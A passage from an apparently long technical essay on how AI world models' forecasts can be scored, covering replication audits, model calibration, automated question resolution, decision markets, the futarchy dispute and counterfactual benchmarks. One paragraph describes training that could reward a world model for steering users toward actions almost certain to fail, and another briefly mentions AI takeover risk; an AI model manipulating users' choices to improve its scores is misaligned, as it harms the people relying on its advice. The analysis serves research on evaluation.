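*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications. The program began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and treated 1,500 as eligible. Research teams started replications for 198 papers and completed them for 164. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated.

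The original sample of papers was random, but each replication needed a team with the right skills, enough money and an interest in the subject. Tyner and colleagues state that random sampling was lost at this step. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%.

Weighting each discipline's replication rate by its share of the original 3,900 papers corrects part of this and gives 49.8%, almost the same as the unweighted figure. But this assumes that, within each discipline, the papers that teams tried to replicate resemble the ones they didn't. A survey experiment that takes an afternoon had a much better chance of being chosen than a study that followed families for ten years, and nobody knows these probabilities. Tyner and colleagues remark that one could easily argue that expensive studies replicate more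 often, less often or equally often.

The forecasts could be checked against even fewer outcomes. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of collecting human forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS used structured group discussions. The study checked both against 37 replications. For both methods, a paper that replicated had a median 0.76 chance of having received a higher forecast than one that didn't. The markets correctly classified papers as likely or unlikely to replicate 73% of the time, and the discussion groups did so 68% of the time.

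With 37 outcomes, the standard error of such a percentage is about 7 points, so these results can't show which method is better. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but these are for each method's best-performing metric. Picking the best of several metrics on so few outcomes tends to overstate accuracy.

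SCORE also tested AI systems. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* that three systems partly matched human judgments but failed to tell replicable claims from the rest. The Center for Open Science later ran a public competition. In the first round, ten teams estimated how likely each of 132 claims was to replicate, and none beat a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by always answering 50%. Claims replicated about half the time, whatever probability the teams' systems had given them.

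The organizers then released the outcomes as training data. In the second round, 15 teams forecast 130 new claims, and the best model from every team scored below 0.25. Claims given higher probabilities now replicated more often, although those rated least likely to replicate succeeded more often than predicted and those rated most likely succeeded less often. Some of the improvement may be due to new teams or better language models rather than the released outcomes. The organizers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they consider automated forecasts a workable way to assess research.

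### Can a model's confidence replace an audit?

An evaluator could save money by trusting a model where it is confident and paying for experiments only where it is unsure. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues tested whether current models are good enough for this. They wrote 405 multiple-choice, numerical and free-form questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments in papers published after March 2025. Models answered 14% to 26% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts.

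The models and the experts also rated their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts' feasibility ratings tracked their accuracy: they were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they considered feasible. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence and high feasibility.

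Even a small audit would expose a failure this large. In a random sample of ten answers given with "very high confidence", about two would be correct. If that phrase is taken to mean 80%, a model that was right 80% of the time would get two or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 such audits.

Sehwag and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the successors to those models may do better. A confidence rating from 1 to 5 is also cruder than a probability, and a system built as a world model might be better calibrated, but an evaluator would need audits to establish this. The questions cover only experiments that somebody paid for and published, so good results on them would be weak evidence about experiments that nobody has thought worth paying for.

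### Automated resolution

The cost of an audit can also fall. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web access to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and other agents to resolve them in January 2026. Three agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, running on a different model, stepped in on the 131 questions where they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled the other five because they had no valid answer.

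An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand to check the resolver. The expert found four errors, two of them wrong answers and two of them questions that should have been annulled. In total, three of the 100 questions deserved annulment, including one that the system had caught. One of the three had to be annulled because a US government shutdown had interrupted the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. They estimate the resolver's error rate at 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

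Each manual resolution took 13 minutes on average. Resolving all 1,499 questions by hand would have taken about 325 hours, compared with 22 hours for the random check.

Resolver errors matter most for probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a resolver marks 2% of true statements false and 2% of false statements true, and a world model is perfectly calibrated on statements to which it assigns a 1% probability. The resolver will mark about 3% of these statements true, and two-thirds of those will be errors. Someone who trusted the resolver would conclude that the model underestimates the probability of rare events by a factor of three.

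The low error rate also applies only to questions that are easy to resolve. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and Bosse and colleagues kept only those that passed several filters, one of which required an agent to be very certain that another agent could find the answer. The resolver only had to look up answers that somebody had already published. This kind of system makes forecasts about court rulings and interest rates cheaper to score, but it doesn't replicate a study or inspect two million lines of software.

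### When no audit is possible

A low audit probability reduces the expected cost of checking a claim, but not the actual cost if the claim is drawn. If a claim would cost $40 million to settle and has one chance in 1,000 of being drawn, its expected cost is only $40,000. But an evaluator with $1 million couldn't pay if it were drawn, so its real audit probability is zero. Even if the evaluator could pay, that one claim would count as 1,000 claims in the weighted total and could outweigh all the others combined.

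Some tests are forbidden no matter how much money is available. Whether a certain altered flu virus would spread between people is as definite a question as whether the hospital's software has a flaw, and researchers could settle it by infecting volunteers, but no ethics board would let them. A resolution council could still give an opinion. But a council wouldn't necessarily have more information than the forecasters it was judging, as *AI safety forecasting questions* notes about the risk that a very large training run leads to human extinction or permanent AI takeover.

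Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are impossible to audit, and random audits of the other 950 show that 80% of them, or about 760, are true. Leaving sampling error aside, the share of true claims in the full set is between 76%, if all 50 are false, and 81%, if all 50 are true. As far as the audits show, the share among the 50 themselves could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. These 50 have no overlap with the audited claims unless the evaluator can justify describing them in a way that also fits some of the audited claims.

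## Conditional questions whose condition may not occur

An AI world model might forecast that unemployment will be higher in a year if the central bank raises its rate in December. If the bank raises the rate, the scorer can check the unemployment figures a year later. Otherwise, there is no outcome to check, however large the audit budget, and scorers usually annul the question.

Prediction markets refund traders when a question's condition doesn't occur. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, conditional on Dynomight dropping the pseudonym. Someone who buys the contract for 12 cents gets a refund if Dynomight still uses the pseudonym at the end of 2027. Otherwise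 the contract pays $1 if Dynomight has come out against aspartame and nothing if not. With a world model, the scorer leaves a forecast out of the average if its condition didn't occur.

Logic textbooks use a different rule, under which "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Under that rule, a model could earn an excellent score by giving 99% to any such statement with an unlikely condition.

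Like random selection, annulment keeps honest reporting optimal. As long as A has some chance of happening, the best report is the probability of B given that A happens.

The record of resolved questions will mostly contain those whose conditions were likely. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 conditional questions, 500 with a condition that has a 90% chance of occurring and 500 with one that has a 2% chance. About 450 of the questions with likely conditions will resolve, but only about ten of those with unlikely ones. The overall calibration figures would hardly change if the model's answers to the questions with unlikely conditions were badly wrong.

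### Observing a condition and bringing it about

Scored conditional questions test P(B | A), the probability of B given that A happens. Someone deciding whether to do A instead needs P(B | do(A)), the probability of B if someone brings A about. Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly, if at all.

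The two probabilities can differ when the person deciding has information that also bears on the outcome. For example, central banks tend to raise interest rates when firms are hiring quickly. A rise makes borrowing more expensive, but it is also evidence that the economy was already strong, and a good forecast of unemployment given a rise accounts for both.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when a pandemic is bad, so a forecaster convinced that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't.

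Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that severe and mild waves of an epidemic are equally likely, and that governments impose a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. In a severe wave, the chance of high mortality is 60% with a mandate and 80% without. In a mild wave it is 10% with a mandate and 20% without. Out of 1,000 waves, we would expect the following:

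| Wave | Mandate | Waves | High mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Severe | No | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Mild | No | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Before each wave, when only the government can tell how severe it will be, a tester asks a world model for the probability of high mortality with and without a mandate. The tester later resolves the question whose condition occurred and annuls the other. Mortality was high in 250 of the 500 waves with a mandate (50%) and 160 of the 500 without one (32%). A model that answers 50% and 32% every time is perfectly calibrated.

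But if governments imposed a mandate in every wave, mortality would be high in 60% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones, or 35% overall. If they never imposed one, it would be high in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones, or 50% overall. A policymaker who read the model's calibrated answers as estimates of the mandate's effect would conclude that a mandate raises the risk of high mortality by 18 percentage points, when it lowers that risk by 15.

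A model that gave the policymaker the right numbers, 35% with a mandate and 50% without, would look miscalibrated. Its expected Brier score would be worse by (0.50 − 0.35)², or about 0.02, when there was a mandate and by (0.50 − 0.32)², or about 0.03, when there wasn't. Training it on these scores would push it towards 50% with a mandate and 32% without.

This is another case of outcome-dependent scoring. Mortality was high in 410 of the 1,000 waves. The question about mandates resolved in 61% of those waves, but in only 42% of the other 590. With a = 0.61 and b = 0.42, the earlier formula gives a high-mortality frequency of 50% among the waves where the question resolved, compared with 41% overall.

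Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the government implements the policy immediately, with everything else held equal. This wording makes the question about the right quantity, but the outcomes of mandates that governments chose for their own reasons still don't show whether an answer is correct. For forecasts of COVID-19 policies, Karger and colleagues instead scored forecasters against each other's answers.

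Adding the severity of the wave to the question works in this example. The calibrated answers are then the four percentages in the table, and the policymaker can see that a mandate helps in both kinds of wave. In practice, though, governments may act on information that no scorer has recorded.

### When the forecasts influence the decision

So far, the governments have ignored the model. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that conditional markets should advise decisions, an idea he called futarchy when applied to government, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. The decision-maker opens one market for each possible action, compares the prices, takes the action that looks best and voids the other markets. Forecasters can then profit by influencing which action the decision-maker takes.

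*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert instead claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company will choose solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

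Training could have a similar effect on a world model, even though the model doesn't collect payments. Suppose developers average a model's Brier scores, where lower is better, over the actions that users took after consulting it. The best expected score is about 0.01 for an action with a 1% chance of success and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. If the training rewards a model for how its forecasts change users' choices, it could favor a model that steers users towards actions almost certain to fail.

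In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best strategy in a decision market if there is an action the decision-maker will never take. Two experts who disagree only about that action agree about everything that could affect their scores, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. Othman and Sandholm had already shown this for decision-makers who always take the best-looking action.

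### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues address this by choosing the action at random, giving every action a positive probability, and dividing the score by the probability of the action chosen. Random audits use the same weighting.

Experts can therefore expect the same total score as if the decision-maker had tried every action and scored every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on those unless the assistant gives the others more weight.

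A lottery also solves the causal problem. If governments had drawn lots to decide on mandates, severe waves would have been equally common with and without one, and the scored questions would have shown 35% and 50%. In fact, the scorer can recover these numbers from the table without a lottery, using the 80% and 20% chances of a mandate. For waves with a mandate, the weighted number with high mortality is

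240/0.8 + 10/0.2 = 350,

and for waves without one it is

80/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 500,

each out of 1,000. But this requires that nothing else relevant to mortality influenced the governments' choices, such as how full the hospitals were. A lottery ensures this by design, whereas someone using historical records has to assume it.

The disadvantage of a lottery is that the decision-maker sometimes has to take an action that looks worse. Suppose a government uses a lottery to impose a mandate in 95% of waves and go without one in the other 5%, and that going without raises the risk of high mortality by 15 percentage points. Over 1,000 waves, the lottery would cause seven or eight more waves with high mortality. In return, the scorer could evaluate about 50 forecasts of what happens without a mandate.

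Each of those 50 forecasts would count 20 times, which makes the average score very noisy. A calibrated forecast of 80% has an ordinary Brier score of 0.04 four times out of five and 0.64 otherwise, with an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.24. If the action has a 5% chance of being taken, the weighted score is zero 95% of the time, 0.8 about 4% of the time and 12.8 about 1% of the time. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation is now 1.28. The scorer would need about 28 times as many decisions to estimate the average as precisely as if every forecast were scored.

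Weighted payments have the same problem. Chen and colleagues show that the most a decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance of choosing an action approaches zero. If a company would owe experts at most $1,000 for any action under ordinary scoring and has a budget of $20,000, it can't give any action less than a 5% chance.

They also doubt that people would go through with the lottery. A manager who has just learned which of two developers is faster would have to risk hiring the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Their 2014 article suggests instead asking a single expert to recommend an action, with payments set so that the expert earns most by naming the one the company would prefer. This needs no lottery, but it doesn't produce a scored probability for each rejected action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision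 Markets* (2023) also tries to avoid lotteries, by scoring forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences. The scores then don't depend on which action the decision-maker takes, but they are useful only if the proxies are closely related to the consequences.

### The 2025 dispute over futarchy

In 2025, Dynomight and Hanson disagreed about how much this problem matters in practice. Dynomight argued that conditional markets can't guide decisions because their prices reflect correlation rather than causation. Traders might expect a lower Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk, for example, but only because a falling share price would get him fired. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had already made this argument, as had Dynomight in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*.

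Dynomight uses a thought experiment with two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the decision-maker promises to follow the market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. After a week of trading, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and each contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and its holders will get their money back.

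Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts would solve this, as long as a low closing price cancels the bets. The proof resembles Chen and colleagues'. Two traders whose beliefs differ only about what would happen in the canceled cases will bid the same amount, even if they disagree about how likely heads is overall.

Bolton Bailey then tried the two coins in a real market and revealed coin B's type 24 hours before trading closed. Until then, traders had priced coin B well above coin A, but by the close, the prices reflected the coins' true chances.

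Dynomight responded with a harder version. Each day, the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately. If it is 2, the organizer reveals the type of coin B. Otherwise, nothing happens. Out of 100 such markets, about 50 close before the reveal, and the organizer flips coin B in all of these because it has the higher price. In the other 50, the organizer flips coin B only in the 29 or 30 where it always lands heads. Bets on coin B therefore go ahead about 80 times and pay out 59 times, so a contract is worth about 74 cents. By the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at 62 cents, and the organizer would still flip it instead of coin A if the market closed before the reveal.

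Hanson agreed that prices are badly biased in both versions, but only because someone makes the decision using new information that comes out after traders set the prices. Bailey's closing prices fit this account, since no new information came out between them and the decision. Hanson has advised decision-makers since 2006 to avoid this sequence by letting people with access to their information trade, and by announcing each decision just before they make it.

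For the harder version, he proposed splitting the choice into daily decisions, each with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B or wait. No new information can then come out between the setting of prices and the decision.

Hanson's conditions would work, but they are hard to meet when decision-makers have something to hide. In one of Dynomight's examples, the chair of Tesla's board is rumored to want to ruin Musk. If she fired him, traders would take this as a sign that she might damage the company in other ways. She is unlikely to let people who know her intentions trade on them.

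*Decision Selection Bias*, another post on Hanson's blog, suggests a less harmful lottery for such cases. A futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, although the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. One reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. It would, because otherwise the price would also reflect changes rejected on their merits.

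For a world model, Dynomight's criticism applies to nearly any record of past decisions, because people made those decisions using information the model didn't have. Hanson's advice is more useful for new decisions, because users can tell the model everything they know before asking about each option, and then choose based only on its answers. They would still need evidence that the model's answers about causes are accurate, and scores on past decisions may not provide it.

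### Conditions that nobody would bring about

Conditional questions cause the least trouble when nobody chooses whether the condition occurs. For example, a tester can ask how much damage a hurricane will do if it reaches a certain coast, and score the answer when one does. Over several seasons, the scored cases test the model's estimates of the probability of damage given that a hurricane arrives, which is what people preparing for one need.

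When people do choose the condition, as with rate rises and mandates, the record overlaps with questions about what will happen given that choice. To test what the choice causes, the record must also contain each option in every kind of situation decision-makers could distinguish. Suppose governments had imposed a mandate in every severe wave. The record would then have no scored cases of a severe wave without a mandate, so the chance of high mortality in such a wave could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the overall risk without mandates could be anywhere between 10% and 60%. Since the risk with a mandate in every wave is 35%, the record wouldn't show whether mandates help.

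Some actions have no overlap because nobody would choose them in any situation. No central bank would raise its rate to 50% in ordinary economic conditions just to find out what happens to unemployment. Deciding by lottery wouldn't help. Even if the bank promised to raise the rate with a chance of one in 1,000, it wouldn't keep that promise if the lottery selected the increase, so the real chance would still be zero.

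People who always follow a model's advice can prevent a question's condition from ever occurring. Suppose a model gives wind projects a 20% chance of making a profit when the true chance is 60%, and correctly gives solar projects 50%. A company that always picks the option with the higher forecast will never build a wind project, so the mistake will never show up in the model's scores. A guardrail that blocks every action with a bad enough forecast has the same effect.

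## Counterfactual questions about what would have happened

Unlike a conditional question, which can still resolve if its condition occurs, a counterfactual question depends on a condition that can no longer occur. No amount of money or waiting will show how many residents would have died if the city in the school-closure statement had acted two weeks earlier.

Suppose a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program. Her test score at the end of the year is Y₁, and the score she would have had under the standard program is Y₀. The program's effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both scores, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

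Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on concludes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier and lights rarely turn on by themselves. Nobody can test this assumption for that moment, but few people would doubt it.

The other way to resolve a counterfactual question is to estimate an average instead of one individual's outcome. In a randomized drug trial, each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other. If a world model predicts that half of the 5,000 untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, the treated patients' recovery rate is a good check on that prediction, but not on a prediction that one particular untreated patient would have recovered.

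### Pearl's three steps

A world model still needs a way to assign a probability to the school-closure statement. The standard procedure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes its three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to update beliefs about the background circumstances. Action changes the fact in question but keeps those circumstances, and prediction works out what follows.

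Suppose the city closed its schools three weeks after its first case and 100 residents died that spring. Suppose also that, in a model, deaths equal a number U that varies by city, plus 20 for each week of delay.

1. Update on the evidence: 100 = U + 20 × 3, so U = 40.
2. Change the fact: the delay is now one week.
3. Predict: 40 + 20 × 1 = 60 deaths, or 40 fewer than in reality.

If the model skipped the first step, it would predict deaths for a typical city that closes its schools after a week, ignoring the evidence that the 100 deaths provide about this city. Here the 100 deaths determine U exactly, but usually several values remain possible, and the model averages its predictions over them, which can produce a probability such as 70%.

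Suppose that in another model, deaths equal U, doubled for each week of delay. Then 100 = U × 2³, so U = 12.5, and a delay of one week would have meant 25 deaths, or 75 fewer. Both models fit what happened in this city perfectly. Data from other cities might show which equation fits better, but even excellent data can fail to show exactly how the background circumstances enter the model, and the textbook warns that counterfactual answers depend on this too.

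### A trial with a known average effect

Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 50% of patients recover with a drug and 20% recover without it. The average effect is 30 percentage points. There are four possible types of patient, and the trial doesn't reveal how common each type is. These two populations would both produce the same results:

| Type of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
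| Recovers either way | 20% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 30% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| Recovers in neither case | 50% | 30% |

In the first population the drug never does any harm, while in the second it prevents one patient in five from recovering.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that these two populations are the extremes. If a share p₁ of patients recovers with the drug and a share p₀ without it, the share who recover only with the drug is

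at least p₁ − p₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀.

In this trial, between 30% and 50% of patients recover only with the drug. The share can't exceed 50% because only 50% of patients recover with the drug. The average effect, 30 percentage points, is the share who recover only with the drug minus the share who recover only without it. Since the second share can't be negative, the first must be at least 30%.

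The bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without more assumptions or a different kind of data. The standard error of the 50% is 5 percentage points with 100 patients in each group and 0.05 points with a million. The larger trial estimates the two ends of the range more precisely, but they remain 20 points apart. In an audit, by contrast, the uncertainty keeps shrinking as the evaluator checks more claims.

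Of every 50 patients who took the drug and recovered, between 30 and 50 would have stayed ill without it, so the probability that a given one of them needed the drug is anywhere from 60% to 100%. One world model could answer 60% and another 100%, and both could be perfectly calibrated on every recovery in the trial. Recorded outcomes can help score forecasts about groups of such patients, but not forecasts about what would have happened to one of them.

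The difficulty also arises when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a general formula that uses both trial and observational data to give the sharp bounds for any number of treatments and outcomes.

### What can narrow the range

If doctors are sure that the drug never prevents a recovery, the uncertainty disappears. Population 2 is then impossible, and exactly 30% of patients recover only because of the drug. For a patient who took it and recovered, the probability of having needed it is 60%. Tian and Pearl call the doctors' assumption monotonicity. It can be partly tested, because it implies that when similar patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, between 20% and 50% of them will recover. If 55% did, some of them must have recovered only because they avoided the drug. But a rate of 35%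 wouldn't prove that the drug never prevents a recovery.

Weaker assumptions can also tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so using incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which.

*Stratified Analysis of ‘Probabilities of Causation’* (2012) shows that more information about each patient can also help where more patients would not. Suppose half the patients in the trial carry a genetic marker. All the carriers recover with the drug and 40% of them recover without it, while nobody without the marker recovers in either case. The overall recovery rates are still 50% with the drug and 20% without it. But since every carrier recovers with the drug, it can't have prevented any of them from recovering. Exactly 60% of carriers, or 30% of all patients, therefore recover only with the drug, and this conclusion requires no assumption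 about harm.

One of Tian and Pearl's examples combines a trial with records of what people chose to do. A man has died after taking a drug, and his family's lawyers argue that it killed him. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. This suggests the drug caused only two of the 16 deaths, or 12.5%. But among 2,000 people who chose for themselves whether to take it, two of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

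According to the trial, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The 28 who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and, apart from sampling error, the probability that the drug killed the man is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and real data will rarely be so convenient. Still, the example shows that data on groups can occasionally settle a counterfactual about one person. An evaluator could then mark a world model's answer right or wrong without observing the outcome it describes. The school-closure statement has no trial behind it, only records of cities that closed their schools at different times for their own reasons, so even the average effect is uncertain.

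### Superhuman Othello and other tests nobody ran

Some questions are counterfactual only because nobody ran a test at the time. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of researchers who volunteered to judge hard-to-resolve questions, gave an example about the board game Othello. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at Othello just by playing against itself. The forecast was very probably right, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had by then mastered chess and Go that way. But if nobody had built an Othello version, a strict scorer would have marked the forecast wrong.

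A forecaster who expects strict scoring has to predict what programmers will find interesting. If the forecaster thinks the program has a 90% chance of being possible and, if it is, a 20% chance of being built, the best report is 18%. The score then has little to do with progress in AI. To avoid this, the council asked whether an experiment with 2020 technology and limited resources would succeed, and let experts decide.

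In this case, though, someone could still run the experiment with a 2020-era computer, the methods published by then and some money. The Othello question is therefore much like the one about the hospital's software, and an evaluator could include it in a random audit. As in a backtest, testers would have to keep out later knowledge, such as better training settings. A yes would also be easier to establish than a no, because if one team failed, another might still have succeeded.

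Holland gives two assumptions under which someone can try both options on the same unit, one after the other. The result must not depend on when the test takes place, and trying the first option must not change how the unit responds to the second. Software comes close to meeting both. If the hospital kept a copy of its records system as it was in March, testers can find out today whether a certain attack would have got through then. A laboratory can similarly check a stored blood sample to see whether a test in January would have detected an infection.

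People are harder to test this way. A patient who has recovered from pneumonia can't have the same pneumonia again without the drug. If the complaint is recurring headaches, a doctor can alternate the drug and a placebo at random over many months and learn how often the drug helps this patient. The result is still an average, this time over headaches, and it remains as uncertain as before whether the drug cured last Tuesday's headache. The city can't repeat the spring of 2020 either, because the virus is no longer new and many residents now have some immunity.

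Sometimes a question about the past can be turned into one about the future. Tian and Pearl consider a man in the lawsuit data who has avoided the drug and survived, and who wonders whether to start taking it. The probability that he would have died had he taken it is between 0.2% and 3.1%. If his sensitivity to the drug hasn't changed, this is also his risk if he starts now. They suggest measuring this risk by giving the drug to a random sample of people like him, so that the question of their average risk would have a scorable answer. They think it is reasonable to assume that patients and machines stay constant in this way, but less so for economies, where conditions change too quickly.

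### "Counterfactual" benchmarks from 2026

Several recent benchmarks have "counterfactual" in their titles or descriptions, but they measure different things. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used five real news stories, including the US dispute over TikTok and the escalation of US tariffs. It replaced all the names and shifted every date within a story by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Language models read each disguised story up to a cutoff and then forecast what happened next.

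SocietyBench is a backtest of ordinary forecasting. Its stories are about real people and companies, disguised with false names to keep models from using memorized answers. Wang and colleagues call these stories "counterfactual social worlds", but answers are scored against what really happened. The correct answer to questions about invented developments is no, because the developments didn't happen, and no question is about what would have followed if they had.

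When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the average score for probabilities rose by only one point out of 100. The models may not have been relying on memory, or they may have recognized the stories even in disguise. The first explanation seems more likely, because three language models had tried to identify the event behind each story before its release, and none could.

Wang and colleagues call their score a calibration score, but it is based on the average distance between the reported probability and the outcome, which is not a proper score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an honest report of 70% has an expected distance of 0.42, while a report of 100% has a lower, and therefore better, distance of 0.30. GPT-5.5 came first with 75.3 points, against 50 for always answering 50%. Wang and colleagues report that the models rank in the same order under the Brier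 score. But about half the questions have the answer yes by design, which limits the scores in the same way as Hindcast's.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, do ask about things that didn't happen. Their system, TADiff, receives a series of past measurements, such as traffic on a road, and a text describing future conditions. For a counterfactual forecast on real data, they pair the series with the text from a different series. There is no true outcome to compare the forecast with, so they train a separate model to give it two consistency scores. One is higher when the forecast shares the lasting features of the series' past, and the other is higher when the forecast fits the text.

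To check these scores, Gu and colleagues gave the scoring model a real continuation and asked it to pick the matching past from three candidates. It was right 55% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 33% for guessing. For the matching text, it was right 78% to 98% of the time. This shows that the scores are informative, but only for pairs that occurred together.

A forecast can also fit the text and still be wrong. Gu and colleagues generated artificial series whose true continuations they knew and tested nine systems on them. VerbalTS had the second-best text score and the largest error. (It also had the worst score for consistency with the past, so the two scores together gave some reason to doubt its forecasts.) TADiff did well on both, but Gu and colleagues had fine-tuned it to raise these scores. On real traffic data, the fine-tuning improved the scores, but the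 average error on actual outcomes rose from 0.31 to 0.35.

The texts are also a problem, because for three of the four real datasets Gu and colleagues wrote them from features extracted from the series themselves. These texts describe the shape of the continuation, such as a rise or a peak, rather than an outside event that might cause it. A good text score on these datasets therefore shows that the system can draw the curve described in the text, but not that it can predict what a World Cup final would do to traffic.

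Simulators can provide the true outcome of an individual counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene twice with a different action by the driver. In one scene, a car approaches an intersection and a red car emerges from a side street. The second run shows that the red car would still have emerged if the first car's driver had accelerated. But a world model given only the new path and the footage from before the red car emerged generated a plausible video without the red car.

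The model had skipped Pearl's first step because it never received the evidence of what happened next. Zhang and colleagues then supplied that evidence by projecting the later footage into the new camera position and letting the model fill in the rest. This recovered much of what had been missing with both world models they tested.

They could score these answers because the simulator's program gave them the complete mechanism, which is unknown in the drug trial. They also kept the other road users on fixed paths, which is realistic for only about a second after the driver does something different. A good record in CARLA would show that a world model can carry out the three steps under the simulator's rules. To rely on that record for a real crash, an investigator would have to argue that the real drivers would have behaved like the simulated ones.

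## Catastrophes after which nobody can keep score

A struggling firm hires an adviser to estimate its risk of going bankrupt this quarter and promises a bonus for accuracy, payable when the quarter ends. As in Lehmann's example, a bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser does best to report zero whatever the real risk. Suppose the bonus is $10,000 times one minus the Brier score, and the adviser privately puts the risk at 30%. Reporting 30% earns $9,100 if the firm survives, for an expected bonus of $6,370. Reporting 0% earns $10,000 if the firm survives, for an expected bonus of $7,000.

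The firm can solve this by moving the money to an outside account that pays whether or not the firm goes bankrupt. The adviser then earns $7,900 on average for an honest report, and still earns $7,000 for a report of 0%. This works because the courts, the bank and the adviser all survive a bankruptcy, so someone can still establish that the firm failed and the adviser can still spend the money.

A world model can make the same mistake even when no bonus is involved. Suppose a developer trains one on a database of 1,000 firms that each had a 10% chance of failing. The owner has deleted most of the firms that closed, so the database contains all 900 survivors but only 20 of the 100 failures. A model trained on these records will learn to predict a failure risk of about 2.2%, and that estimate will look well calibrated if the developer tests it on records from the same database.

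The adviser knows the risk and has a reason to hide it, while the model's output reflects its data. An outside account would make the adviser honest, but it wouldn't restore the firms deleted from the model's data. The developer needs the court records to do that.

Human extinction would create both problems and remove both remedies. Nobody could collect from the outside account, and there would be no court records.

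### How the best-scoring report shrinks

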